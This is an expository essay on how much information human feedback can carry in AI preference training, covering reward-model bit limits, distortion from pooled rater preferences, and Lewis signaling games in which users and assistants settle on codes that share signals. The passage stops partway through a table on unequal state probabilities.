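Their rewards were for correct mathematics, whereas in preference training the reward usually comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons. The reward model can give a finely graded score to any number of answers, but its scores add no information about what people want beyond what the comparisons contained, because processing data can't add information about its source (the data processing inequality). If a company trains its reward model on 50,000 comparisons, they supply at most 50,000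 bits about the raters' preferences, or about 9,400 if three out of four of the raters' judgments are right, and running ten million more training episodes with that reward model doesn't raise the limit.

This makes it surprising that such training works as well as it does. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that models often improve markedly within ten training steps. It speculates that this happens because the few bits all concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns by predicting text has little to do with any one task. A few bits are enough to train a model that is already close to the desired behavior, but not to teach one a language from scratch.

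In the ranking example, too, the assistant needs 6.9 bits only if all 120 rankings are equally likely. If it already knows enough about people to narrow the rankings down to four, two good comparisons can identify the right one. The number of bits needed to convey a preference therefore depends on what the assistant already knows. The essay assumes that the reward correctly represents what people want, but a few bits could presumably move a model just as quickly toward a reward that doesn't.

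### Whether more labels can help

Some information may be lost before the person gives any feedback. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats feedback as a two-stage channel in which what the person really wants, $U$, leads to a judgment in their mind, $H$, which leads to the feedback, $Y$. By the data processing inequality, the feedback can't convey more about $U$ than the narrower stage lets through. If users have only a vague sense that an answer was good or bad, their judgment contains at most 1 bit, and a five-star rating conveys no more about what they want than a thumbs up or down.

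Cao then derives a lower limit on how badly a system must do. Imagine $M$ equally likely things that the person might want, each with its own right act. The right act costs at most $\varepsilon$ and any other at least $\varepsilon + \Delta$, on a scale from 0 to 1. A result known as Fano's inequality says how often any decoder must mistake one target for another if the signal carries at most $C$ bits. Multiplying by the cost of a mistake gives a floor under the average loss $R$:

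$$R \ge (\varepsilon + \Delta)\left(1 - \frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}\right)$$

If the bracket is negative, the floor is zero. (Cao uses natural logarithms, with log 2 in place of the 1.) Suppose an assistant has to find a user's ranking of five answers from a single five-star rating. The loss is 1 for any wrong ranking and 0 for the right one, so $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\Delta = 1$. With $C = 2.32$ and $M = 120$, the floor is 0.52, so the assistant must be wrong at least 52 percent of the time. The true error rate here is much higher, at least 96 percent, because five ratings can point to at most 5 of the 120 rankings.

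The formula does not include the number of labels in the training data. Cao concludes that more labels alone can't get a system below the floor if the capacity and the number of possible targets stay fixed. Cao suggests that this may help explain why models trained on ever more feedback still deviate from what people intend.

The conclusion depends on what the extra labels are about. In Cao's setup, the decoder receives one piece of feedback per target, and each new label in the dataset comes with a newly drawn target. More data of this kind can teach the system to read labels better, but the formula already accounts for the best possible reading. An example is the three-button game in which a user's preferred style changes from one occasion to the next. The assistant may learn the code from a thousand earlier rounds, but it can't learn from them which style the user wants today.

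A lasting preference is different because the system can ask about it again. If the user's replies are independent given the preference, $n$ of them carry up to $nC$ bits, and the floor for the ranking task becomes

$$R \ge 1 - \frac{nC+1}{\log_2 M}$$

When 75 percent of comparison replies are correct, the floor is 0.58 after ten replies, 0.31 after twenty and zero after 32. More labels cross the original bound if they concern the same target.

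If a person forms a judgment once and then reports it many times, repetition removes slips in the reporting but can't recover what the judgment left out. A rater who mistakes confident answers for accurate ones will still prefer the confident answer the hundredth time. Cao's floor still applies to errors of this kind, though only at the capacity of the first stage, in which the person forms the judgment. The remedy is to change what the person judges, perhaps by supplying the facts that the confident answer got wrong.

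*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) derives a different kind of limit, on how many bits several parties must exchange to agree. When $N$ people and AI systems must agree on $M$ objectives with high probability, with their estimates no more than $\varepsilon$ apart, they need to exchange on the order of $M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits in the worst case, even if all of them are perfectly rational. The proof in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), gives each party a private number and makes every objective depend on the sum of these numbers. For two parties to agree within 0.01 with 95 percent probability, one has to send the other at least 5.6 bits per objective, or about 560 bits for a hundred objectives.

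That is not much for one user and one assistant. The proof obtains $N^2$ by adding up the communication between every pair of parties. This seems too high for its own example, because one party could collect a rounded number from each of the others and send back the total, using a number of messages that grows only in proportion to $N$. A stronger bound, for parties who start from different beliefs and change them only gradually with each bit, also grows with the number of situations an objective has to cover. That number can be enormous, so it is probably the more serious obstacle.

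### How strongly a person prefers something

The number of bits in feedback doesn't show what those bits are about. Some differences between preferences never affect the feedback, so no amount of feedback will reveal them.

Suppose two users both like brief answers best, step-by-step answers second and worked examples least. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first user values the three styles at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the second at 1, 0.1 and 0. If neither ever makes a mistake, they answer every comparison of two styles the same way. But they would want different things from an assistant choosing between a step-by-step answer and a new format that is equally likely to turn out as good as a brief answer or as bad as a worked example. The new format is worth 0.5 on average to both users, so the first would prefer the step-by-step answer and the second would prefer the new format. The assistant can't tell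 the two users apart by asking them to compare pairs of the three original styles, however many times it asks.

The difference between the two users becomes visible when their replies are inconsistent. Suppose the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the difference between the two answers' rewards, or utilities, by a factor $\beta$ for how reliably people choose what they value more. At $\beta = 5$, the first user picks a brief answer over a step-by-step one 62 percent of the time and the second 99 percent. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that many such replies from one person would reveal all the utilities, up to a constant added to each. The randomness makes a single comparison a worse guide to which answer a person values more, but without it, even repeated comparisons would reveal only the order of the answers and not the distance between them.

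The missing constant matters when the assistant could also do nothing. Utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 produce the same comparisons as −9, −9.1 and −10, so the comparisons don't show whether the best answer is good or only the least bad. Including "no answer" among the options would settle this.

The replies also don't determine $\beta$ and the utilities separately, because the formula contains only their product. A user who picks brief answers 99 percent of the time may care a lot about brevity, or may care little but choose very consistently. The best style for that user is the same either way, but a company that wants to weigh one user's wishes against another's has to assume something about $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues assume that it is the same for everyone.

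### When many people share one label

Companies usually merge the comparisons of many raters, often with few replies from each. This hides how strongly people feel and who disagrees with whom. If A wins half of its comparisons with B, all the raters may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and the other half B. If each rater replied only once, the data would be the same in both cases. The assistant can give either answer in the first case, but in the second it should try to find out which kind of user it has.

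Raters' circumstances, such as their expertise, their language or what they need the answer for, may explain the split. Researchers call these circumstances hidden context when the data do not record them. Hidden context also makes agreement between raters harder to interpret. Two raters who share a preference but each report it correctly only 75 percent of the time agree on 62.5 percent of comparisons. So do two raters who never err, drawn at random from a population in which 75 percent prefer A and 25 percent prefer B. The agreement rate alone therefore cannot show whether raters are making errors or have different preferences.

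In both cases, standard training fits one reward to all the replies. Gölz and colleagues describe the result as the preferences of a "mythical user". Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) found that this reward ranks answers by Borda score, a term from voting theory that here means the share of its comparisons an answer wins.

Gölz and colleagues define a training method's distortion to measure how much utility is lost through the merging. It is the worst-case ratio between the average utility that users could get if the designers knew everyone's utilities and the average they get from the method. A distortion of 1 means that no utility is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of what was possible.

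A question about dessert recipes shows how the loss comes about. Out of 100 candidate recipes, one is free of nuts. For the 20 percent of users with an allergy it is worth 1 and every other recipe 0. The remaining 80 percent find the nut-free recipe slightly dull. It is worth 0 to them, and each of the others 0.1. Let $\beta$ be 5. When the nut-free recipe meets any other, an allergic user picks it 99.3 percent of the time and the rest pick it 37.8 percent of the time. Over the whole population it wins

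$$0.2 \times 0.993 + 0.8 \times 0.378 = 0.501$$

which is practically half. Any two of the other recipes also split the votes evenly, since each user values them equally. The comparisons therefore give no hint that one recipe is special. Yet its average utility is 0.20, while that of each of the others is 0.08. An assistant that picks a recipe at random will almost always pick one that is 2.5 times worse than the best.

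The loss arises because votes don't grow in proportion to how much people care. The allergic users care ten times as much as the others, but their choices are only about four times as far from even odds (49 percentage points versus 12). The other group has four times as many people, so the two groups' votes roughly cancel. If the probability of choosing an answer rose linearly with its utility, adding up the votes would give the right result.

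Gölz and colleagues use a population of this kind to prove that, if each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

in the worst case, even with infinitely many people. This comes to 1.08 at $\beta = 1$, 2.53 at $\beta = 5$ and 5.0 at $\beta = 10$. More reliable raters make the worst case worse, because their choices reveal less about how much they care. A company that improves its raters' consistency will need fewer comparisons to learn what most people prefer, but may find it harder to notice that a minority has more at stake.

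### How much depends on the method

The limit applies to every method, but some methods do much worse. A small version of another example from Gölz and colleagues, again with $\beta = 5$, illustrates this. For 97 percent of users, answer C is worth 1, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0. The other 3 percent value B at 1 and the rest at 0. In direct comparisons, 71 percent of replies favor A over B, and A's average utility is 0.194 against B's 0.03. But B wins 3.6 percent of its comparisons with C, because of the few users who value it highly, while A wins only 3.2 percent. If the data contain several hundred comparisons with C for each one between A and B, the fitted reward ranks B above A.

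This would be harmless if the assistant could give answer C. But companies usually keep a model close to its behavior before preference training, and if the model almost never produced C then, the choice is effectively between A and B. The method picks B and loses a factor of about 6.5. Gölz and colleagues prove that under such a constraint, the loss from standard training can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

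Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to fitting a reward, looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head votes. Here it would choose A. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable factor, whichever pairs people compare and however close the model has to stay to its starting point. They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' choices between two anonymous answers. The leaderboard fits the same kind of reward that Nash learning avoids, so its top model may not be the one that serves users best on average.

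Several replies from each person could help if the system tracks who gave them. In the recipe example, an allergic user who sees the nut-free recipe in two comparisons will almost certainly choose it both times, while other users would do so only about one time in seven if their replies are independent. A method that looks for this pattern could find the recipe, but standard training doesn't look for it. Gölz and colleagues show that, however many replies each person gives, the limit still applies to methods that avoid favoring an answer that loses a majority vote against every other answer. Most voting rules that people consider reasonable have this property. It does harm in the recipe example because, if the share of allergic users were slightly smaller, the nut-free recipe would lose every vote but still be by far the best on average.

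Knowing something about the user can also help. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the assistant respond differently to different, possibly overlapping groups, using information such as account settings or custom instructions. Their method learns from one comparison per person and aims to do well for every group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite answer that the model is allowed to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

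The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They gave the program only one simulated comparison per person and used other ratings to measure its performance. For the group that fared worst, the distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. Both numbers are well below the theoretical extremes, which suggests that populations like the one in the recipe example are uncommon, at least among coffee drinkers.

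Distortion understates what group information can achieve, because it compares a method with the best single policy for everyone. In the recipe example, the best single recipe gives users 0.20 on average. An assistant that knows who has an allergy can give each user a suitable recipe and raise the average to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. But Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better than the original factor if each person gives only one comparison and nothing the assistant observes about users is related to what they want.

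## Equilibria in which different preferences share a signal

Three buttons are enough to convey three styles, but the user and the assistant can settle on a code that conveys less. Suppose they end up with this one:

| The user wants | The user presses | The assistant gives |
|---|---|---|
| a brief answer | circle | brief or step by step, at even odds |
| step by step | circle | brief or step by step, at even odds |
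| a worked example | square or triangle, at even odds | a worked example |

Two styles pool on the circle, while the square and the triangle are synonyms for the third. The user always gets a worked example when they want one, and gets the right answer half the time otherwise. With all three styles equally likely, the share of answers that fit is

$$\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$$

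Skyrms's *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* gives the same figure for partial pooling with three states, compared with 1/3 for total pooling and 1 for a signaling system.

The code conveys 0.92 of the 1.58 bits. The square and the triangle each identify the style the user wants, but the circle leaves two equally likely styles, which is one bit of uncertainty. The user presses the circle two thirds of the time, so the mutual information is $\log_2 3 - \tfrac23 = 0.92$ bits. A user with only two buttons could convey just as much.

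Something similar could happen with ordinary feedback. Users might click thumbs-down both when an answer is wrong and when it is too long, and either click thumbs-up or do nothing when they are content. There would be three signals for three states, but two of the signals would mean "fine" and both complaints would share the third.

### Why neither side can repair the code alone

A user who wants a brief or a step-by-step answer has a 50 percent chance of getting it with the circle and no chance with the other buttons. A user who wants a worked example always gets one with the square or the triangle. The assistant can't do better either, because it has no reason to favor either style when it sees the circle and already responds correctly to the other buttons. The code is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

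The obvious repair is to use the triangle for step-by-step answers, leaving the circle for brief ones and the square for worked examples. This works only if both sides make the change:

| Share of answers that fit | Assistant keeps the old code | Assistant adopts the new code |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps the old code | 67% | 50% |
| User adopts the new code | 50% | 100% |

If only the user changes, every request for a step-by-step answer gets a worked example. If only the assistant changes, half of the requests for worked examples get step-by-step answers. The user still uses the circle to request step-by-step answers but gets brief ones.

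### Strict equilibria

In a strict equilibrium, anyone who changes their own rule does worse. The code above isn't strict, because the user could drop the triangle, or the assistant could respond to the circle with brief answers 60 percent of the time, without doing worse. Huttegger's *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (2007) shows that in Lewis's game with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, the signaling systems are the only strict equilibria.

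Every signaling system is strict, because each button brings exactly one style and any change by one side makes some answers wrong. No other equilibrium is strict. If the user never pressed one of the buttons, the assistant could change its response to that button without affecting the outcome, so in a strict equilibrium the user must use all three. The user also cannot alternate between two buttons for the same style, because both would have to work equally well and the user could drop one without doing worse. Each style therefore has a single button, and since the three styles must cover all three buttons, no two styles share one.

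Most equilibria are not strict. *The Evolution of Vagueness* (O'Connor, 2013) counts 87 Nash equilibria in the game with three states and three signals, leaving out codes in which anyone chooses at random. Six are signaling systems, 72 pool partially and nine pool totally. These counts don't show how often learners end up with each kind of code, which depends on how they learn.

### How partial pooling can persist

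A code that isn't strict can still be hard to displace. Suppose a large group of colleagues use the three buttons to ask one another for explanations, each sending and receiving equally often, and a few of them switch to a different code. The old code is evolutionarily stable if, whatever the new code, those who switch do worse than everyone else while they are few, and neutrally stable if they never do better. Under neutral stability, a different code may survive but has no advantage that would make it spread.

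In 1993 Karl Wärneryd proved that only signaling systems are evolutionarily stable. Signaling systems are also the only neutrally stable codes if each strategy assigns one fixed signal to every state and one fixed act to every signal. Wärneryd took this as a reason to expect trial and error to produce signaling systems. But Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, points out that the different habits of people in a real population together amount to a mixed strategy. If half of the colleagues always answer the circle briefly and the other half always answer it with steps, nobody chooses at random, but anyone who presses the circle has an even chance of getting a brief answer or steps.

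Pawlowitsch worked out which equilibria are neutrally stable once such mixtures count, a result published in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (2008). In plain terms, there are two conditions for equally likely states:

1. Two styles may share a button, but then neither may also use another button. One style may have several buttons, but then none of those buttons may serve another style.
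2. There must not be both a button that nobody presses and a style that nobody ever gives.

The code with the shared circle meets both conditions. As the table above shows, newcomers who use the triangle for steps succeed only 50 percent of the time with colleagues who still use the old code, whether they are sending or receiving. They always succeed with each other, but they rarely meet while they are few. Other newcomers could match the usual 67 percent by pressing the circle for both styles, but they would do no better among themselves.

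A code can be just as informative and still fail the first condition. Suppose the colleagues use the triangle for worked examples and press the circle or the square at random for either of the other two styles. When they see a circle or a square, they give a brief or a step-by-step answer with equal probability. This code also succeeds two thirds of the time and conveys 0.92 bits. But newcomers who use the circle for "brief" and the square for "step by step" do as well as anyone with the rest of the group and always succeed with each other, so their code spreads.

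The second condition fails if everyone stops using the triangle and answers the circle briefly. Requests for steps then always fail, so people who want steps lose nothing by trying the triangle, and they gain whenever they meet someone who reads it as a request for steps. Huttegger argues that a population with partial pooling can reach this point by chance. Shifts in the balance between the square and the triangle, or between the two replies to the circle, leave no one better or worse off, so both balances can drift. Partial pooling is therefore less secure than a signaling system, which recovers from small disturbances.

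In larger games, the stable codes can be much worse. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, describe a family of stable codes that succeed only $2/n$ of the time with $n$ states. With ten styles and ten buttons, nine buttons could mean the same style while the other nine styles share the tenth button. Only 20 percent of answers would fit, and the buttons would convey 0.47 of a possible 3.32 bits, yet the code would still meet both of Pawlowitsch's conditions.

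### Why an assistant may ignore a rare preference

When all states are equally likely, total pooling is never neutrally stable. This changes if one preference is much more common than the other. Suppose there are only two styles and two buttons, and the user wants a brief answer 90 percent of the time and a worked example the other 10 percent. An assistant that is always brief is right 90 percent of the time. Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) also call this pooling in *David Lewis in the Lab*, because the receiver does the same thing whatever the signal.

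Skyrms explains why an assistant that ignores the buttons is hard to replace. If the user presses the buttons at random, an assistant that starts to trust them will be right only 50 percent of the time, down from 90 percent. If the preferences were equally common, trusting the buttons would make no difference, because an assistant that ignored them would also be right half the time. The user can't gain by using the buttons properly either, as long as the assistant ignores them.

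The buttons don't even have to be uninformative. Suppose the user means the circle as "brief" and the square as "worked example", and presses the intended button with probability $a$. When the assistant sees the square, the probability that the user wants a worked example is

$$\frac{0.1\,a}{0.1\,a + 0.9\,(1-a)}$$

If the user is right 80 percent of the time, this probability is only 31 percent, because most squares are mistakes by a user who wanted a brief answer. The buttons convey 0.10 bits, but the assistant does best to ignore them. It should respond to the square only when $a$ exceeds 0.9. Hofbauer and Huttegger show that, in general, the accuracy of the signals must exceed the frequency of the more common state. A user whose accuracy is below the threshold has no incentive to improve it, since the assistant's answer will be the same.

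Pawlowitsch's conditions assume that all states count equally. The 2006 paper suggests that unequal weights would eliminate shared signals, because the receiver would always choose the weightier state. Unequal weights do eliminate the split response to the circle, but two preferences can still share it. Suppose the user in the three-style game wants a brief answer 40 percent of the time, steps 35 percent and a worked example 25 percent. If brief answers and steps share the circle, the assistant should always respond to it with a brief answer. This code is neutrally stable as long as the user keeps using both the square and the triangle for worked examples. The assistant's answers fit the user's preference 65 percent of the time, but the user never gets a step-by-step answer. A preference that isn't rare can therefore go entirely unmet if it shares a signal with a slightly more common one.

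A small cost of sending a signal makes this kind of neglect easier to sustain. *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals* (Jäger, 2008) gives an example with two states, one with a probability of 75 percent and the other 25 percent. One signal is free and the other costs 0.1, while a correct response is worth 1. If the receiver would respond to the costly signal with the act that is correct in the rarer state less than 10 percent of the time, the sender does better by always sending the free signal. The receiver then never gets a reason to treat the costly one differently. The average payoff stays at 0.75, although a signaling system that used both signals would bring 0.975. Writing a comment instead of clicking a thumb might be a costly signal of this kind.

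Ignoring a rare preference is a small loss on average. Skyrms notes that pooling becomes more likely as the probabilities become more unequal, but that the players' average loss from it shrinks. The loss can still be serious for some users. If the 10 percent are people who always want worked examples, rather than occasions on which everyone wants them, those people never get what they want. Even if they always press the square, the assistant does best to answer it briefly if it can't tell the two groups apart and the other 90 percent press the square more than one time in nine.

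Communication about a rare preference can still succeed, because signaling systems are strict equilibria however unequal the probabilities are. The argument also depends on a payoff that treats all errors alike. Skyrms gives the example of predators, which may be rare but are dangerous to ignore. In Hofbauer and Huttegger's model, the weight of a state can reflect both its probability and its importance. Suppose the user asks for a worked example before doing electrical repairs, and getting the right style then matters nine times as much as it does on other occasions. The two styles now have equal weight, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1, so the assistant should heed the buttons if they are at all more accurate than chance. But this helps only if the assistant's own payoff reflects the stakes, which it does not if training counts every thumbs-down equally, whether the answer was dangerous or dull.

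### Vagueness and random error

Several preferences can share a signal without making it vague. Suppose a user prefers a particular answer length, from one to ten paragraphs, and has two buttons to signal it. If the user presses the circle for one to five paragraphs and the square for six to ten, each button covers five preferences, but the boundary between them is sharp. The buttons would be vague if the user always pressed the circle for one to three paragraphs and the square for eight to ten, but sometimes pressed one and sometimes the other for four to seven. O'Connor describes vague signals as having clear cases at both ends and a transition in which either signal may apply.

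With ten lengths and two buttons, the sender has to pool some lengths under one signal, but the signals don't have to be vague. O'Connor studies games in which states have an order and a near miss earns part of the payoff. In the best codes, the sender divides the range into stretches of nearly equal size, with sharp boundaries, and the receiver responds to each signal with the middle of its stretch. In *Towards an ecology of vagueness*, Correia and Franke find it puzzling that every human language is full of vague signals, since they are a poor choice for sharing precise information. In *Ambiguity Is Kinda Good Sometimes* (2015), O'Connor argues that if signals are costly, using one signal for several similar states can be worthwhile even when there are enough signals to avoid pooling.

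Credit for near misses also rules out some of the worse kinds of pooling. Suppose a user sometimes wants a short answer, sometimes a medium one and sometimes a long one, and presses the circle for both short and long. The assistant gives a short answer to the circle and a medium answer to the other two buttons. If only exact matches count, every button fails when the user wants a long answer, so they have no reason to change. If a medium answer earns more credit than a short one, they will press one of the other buttons instead. In O'Connor's game with three states and three signals, this kind of payoff reduces the number of equilibria from 87 to 63 or 57, depending on how quickly the payoff falls with distance.

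A user of code A who makes random errors, hitting the intended button only 80 percent of the time, conveys fewer bits than a user who shares the circle between two styles (0.66 against 0.92) but gets more answers that fit (80 percent against 67). Repetition can reduce the effect of random error but not of pooling. If the first user presses three times, with independent slips, and the assistant follows the majority (guessing if all three buttons differ), about 91 percent of the answers fit. With the shared circle, three presses convey no more than one, because the user presses the circle each time for either style.

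Error and vagueness are harder to separate, because error can make signals vague. *Vagueness and imprecise imitation in signalling games* (Franke and Correia, 2016) shows this in a model where people imitate one another's signals but sometimes mistake one state for a similar one.

A designer who looks only at how consistently people use their signals could therefore misjudge how much a code conveys. The user who sends the circle for two different styles does so every time, and varies the signal only when asking for a worked example, which is the one style the assistant always gets right.

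## How learning settles on a poor convention

A code in which two styles share the circle can persist once a user and an assistant have it, but they might never arrive at it. Whether two players who start with no code always learn a signaling system instead depends on how they learn, how many preferences there are, and how common each one is. Theorists know most about a simple form of reinforcement learning, which they describe with urns and balls.

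### Learning with urns

Give the user three urns, one for each style of answer, and put a circle ball, a square ball and a triangle ball in each. Give the assistant three urns as well, one for each button, and put a "brief" ball, a "steps" ball and an "example" ball in each. A round then goes as follows:

1. Chance picks the style that the user wants.
2. The user draws a ball at random from the urn for that style and presses the button shown on it.
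3. The assistant draws a ball at random from the urn for that button and answers in the style shown on it.
4. Both put their balls back. If the answer fits, each of them also adds another ball of the same kind to the same urn. If it doesn't fit, nothing changes.

A choice therefore becomes more likely in proportion to its past successes. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014) point out in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that players following this rule need to observe only their own payoffs, and may not even know that they are playing a game with someone else.

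Suppose that in the first round the user wants a brief answer and draws a circle, and the assistant draws "brief" from its circle urn. The answer fits, so both add a ball. In the second round the user wants steps and draws a circle again. Two of the four balls in the assistant's circle urn are now "brief", and it draws one of them. The answer doesn't fit, so neither adds a ball. In the third round the user still wants steps and draws a circle, but this time the assistant draws "steps". In the fourth, the user wants a worked example, draws a square and gets one.

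Both players add their balls at the same moment, so the number of circles in the user's "brief" urn always equals the number of "brief" balls in the assistant's circle urn. One table can therefore describe all six urns, with a row for each of the user's urns and a column for each of the assistant's.

| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Worked example | 1 | 2 | 1 |

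The chance that the next answer fits is now 35.8 percent, up from 33.3 percent at the start. But the table already leans toward a shared circle. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, define the efficiency of a pairing of state $i$ with signal $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij}}{x_i\,x_j}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the pairing's share of all the balls in the table, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the shares of its row and its column. On average, a pairing's share grows if its efficiency is above the average for the whole table and shrinks if it is below. The average here, weighted by the number of balls, is 1.075. The circle has an efficiency of 1.2 for brief answers and also for steps, so both pairings tend to grow. All three pairings with the triangle have an efficiency of 1, so the triangle tends to fall behind, although the user needs it if every style is to have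 its own button.

A few lucky rounds could still reverse this, but luck matters less as the urns fill up. In an urn with three balls, one success raises the chance of repeating a choice from a third to a half. In an urn with a thousand balls, it raises the chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Two equally common preferences

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) proved in *Learning to signal* that with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, urn learning converges to a signaling system with probability one. The game also has pooling equilibria, but learning ends in one of them with probability zero.

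A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose there are two styles and two buttons. The user presses the right button for each style, according to one of the two codes, with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, and the assistant reads each button according to the same code with probability $\tfrac12 + b$. The share of answers that fit is then

$$\left(\tfrac12+a\right)\left(\tfrac12+b\right)+\left(\tfrac12-a\right)\left(\tfrac12-b\right) = \tfrac12 + 2ab$$

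If $b$ is slightly above zero, the user does better by raising $a$, which gives the assistant a reason to raise $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are both slightly below zero, the same process strengthens the opposite code. Total pooling is the point where both are exactly zero, and random draws soon move the players away from it.

Learning that always approaches a signaling system can still do so slowly. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran this game 1,000 times for a million rounds each. The success rate was typically above 99.9 percent, but in three runs it was still below 80 percent. When Barrett continued those three runs, they also approached a signaling system.

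### Which codes learning can end in

The guarantee does not extend to three or more states. To describe the possible outcomes, Hu and colleagues draw a dot for every state and every signal. They connect a state to a signal if the sender never stops using that signal in that state, however long the game goes on. The dots then fall into connected groups, which mathematicians call components. The theorem concerns graphs that meet two conditions:

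1. Every component contains only one state or only one signal.
2. Every dot has at least one connection.

A component may thus contain one style with several synonymous buttons, or several styles that pool on one button, but not several of both. Hu and colleagues state in their abstract that learning always ends in a graph with no component that has several of both. Their main theorem is the converse, that every graph meeting the two conditions has a positive probability of being the outcome.

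With two styles and two buttons, only the two signaling systems qualify. A component containing both styles could have only one button, which would leave the other button unconnected. With three of each, fifteen graphs qualify, and six of them are signaling systems. In the other nine, two styles share a button and the third style has the remaining two buttons, as in the code with the shared circle. Urn learning can therefore end in that code, even though both players gain from every improvement and have unlimited time.

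The two conditions closely match Pawlowitsch's conditions for neutral stability. Hu and colleagues show that the stable resting points of urn learning correspond to the neutrally stable codes in which every signal and every act stays in use. So two individuals can get stuck in the same codes that a group would keep when newcomers use a different one.

The number of components determines how often the answers fit. Suppose there are $n$ equally likely styles. If a style has one or more buttons to itself, every request for it succeeds, and such requests make up $1/n$ of the total. If $k$ styles share a button, the assistant responds to it with each of them in some proportions $q_1, \dots, q_k$, which add up to 1. Requests for each style again make up $1/n$ of the total, and they succeed with probability $q_i$, so together these styles contribute

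$$\frac1n\,(q_1 + \dots + q_k) = \frac1n$$

Every component thus adds exactly $1/n$, whatever the proportions. If there are $d$ components, the long-run success rate is

$$\frac{d}{n}$$

The code with the shared circle has two components and three styles, so its success rate is two thirds. Hu and colleagues give an example whose efficiency is 80 percent of the maximum, which matches the success rate of a code with five states and four components.

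The number of bits depends on how the styles are divided as well as on the number of components. If $k$ of the $n$ styles share a button, the user presses it $k/n$ of the time, and each press leaves $\log_2 k$ bits of uncertainty. The code therefore conveys

$$I = \log_2 n - \sum \frac{k}{n}\,\log_2 k$$

where the sum runs over the shared buttons. With eight styles and six components, 75 percent of answers fit. The code conveys 2.5 bits if two buttons are each shared by two styles, but 2.41 bits if one button is shared by three.

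The worst outcome has two components and a success rate of $2/n$, like the stable codes that Hofbauer and Huttegger describe. Urn learning can also end there, by the theorem. Barrett had conjectured that urn learning never ends with a success rate below one half if there are at least as many signals as states. The theorem contradicts this for five or more equally likely states, although such outcomes may be too rare to appear in simulations.

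Hu and colleagues also prove that the chance of success rises on average from round to round until it levels off. A designer who sees an assistant's success rate climb can't infer that the assistant will reach a signaling system, because the rate would also climb if learning were going to end in a shared button.

### How often it happens

The theorem leaves open whether poor codes matter in practice, because a positive probability could be negligible. In Barrett's simulations, poor codes are common. The table gives the share of runs that had not reached full signaling after a million rounds, and how much a code conveys if two states share one signal and every other state has its own.

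| States and signals | Runs short of full signaling | Success with one shared signal | Bits with one shared signal | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% | 67% | 0.92 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 21.9% | 75% | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 59.4% | 87.5% | 2.75 | 3.00 |

As the number of states grows, learning falls short more often, but usually by less. All the failed runs with three states approached a success rate of two thirds, and those with four states approached three quarters. With eight states, if two share a signal, the signals convey only a quarter of a bit less. The long-run success rate averaged over all of Barrett's runs is about 97 percent for three states, 95 percent for four and 92 percent for eight.

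The 59.4 percent figure is mislabeled. Barrett writes that a run counts as a failure if its success rate is below 80 percent, but a run with eight states and one shared signal ends above that, near 87.5 percent. In the detailed results, 54.8 percent of runs fall between 75 and 87.5 percent, 4.5 percent between 62.5 and 75 percent, and 0.1 percent lower still. These add up to 59.4 percent, so the figure must include every run that fell short of full signaling. Most runs in the largest group probably had just one shared signal, since early misses would keep their overall success rate slightly below 87.5 percent. Few of them would count as failures under the 80 percent rule.

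Barrett also reports the contents of the urns from one failed run with three states. Translated to the button example, the user's "brief" urn held 206,214 circles and two other balls. The "steps" urn held 126,805 circles and three other balls. The "example" urn held 186,293 squares, 146,829 triangles and only three circles. The assistant answered the circle briefly 62 percent of the time and with steps 38 percent.

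These players are very unlikely to start repairing their code. The user would have to request steps with the square or the triangle, which happens about once in 42,000 requests for steps. The assistant would then have to answer with steps, which happens about once in 106,000 of those cases. Both happen together in only about one in 4.5 billion requests for steps, and each time would add just one ball to an urn that holds more than a hundred thousand.

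More time therefore helps only at first. With four states, the share of Barrett's runs with a success rate below 80 percent was 95 percent after 1,000 rounds, 32 percent after 10,000, 23 percent after 100,000 and 22 percent after a million. Success is counted from the first round, so early misses weigh heavily in the shorter runs. Barrett then did 100 runs of ten million rounds and another 100 of a hundred million. Of these, 17 failed in the first set and 19 in the second, a difference well within chance.

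Even successful runs are slow by human standards. A user who gives feedback ten times a day would take almost three years to reach 10,000 rounds. If a single user and an assistant both learn this way, the more pressing problem might be that they have not settled on any code yet. A company that pools feedback from millions of users would get through the rounds much faster, but only if the users shared the same habits.

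### When some preferences are more common

Unequal preferences make full signaling much less likely. Barrett tested this in the game with three states and three signals, using 100 runs of a million rounds for each set of probabilities.

| Probabilities of the three states | Runs with full signaling | Runs with one rarer state's worth of errors | Runs with two rarer states' worth | Share of the possible gain |
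|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 92 | 8 | 0 | 96% |
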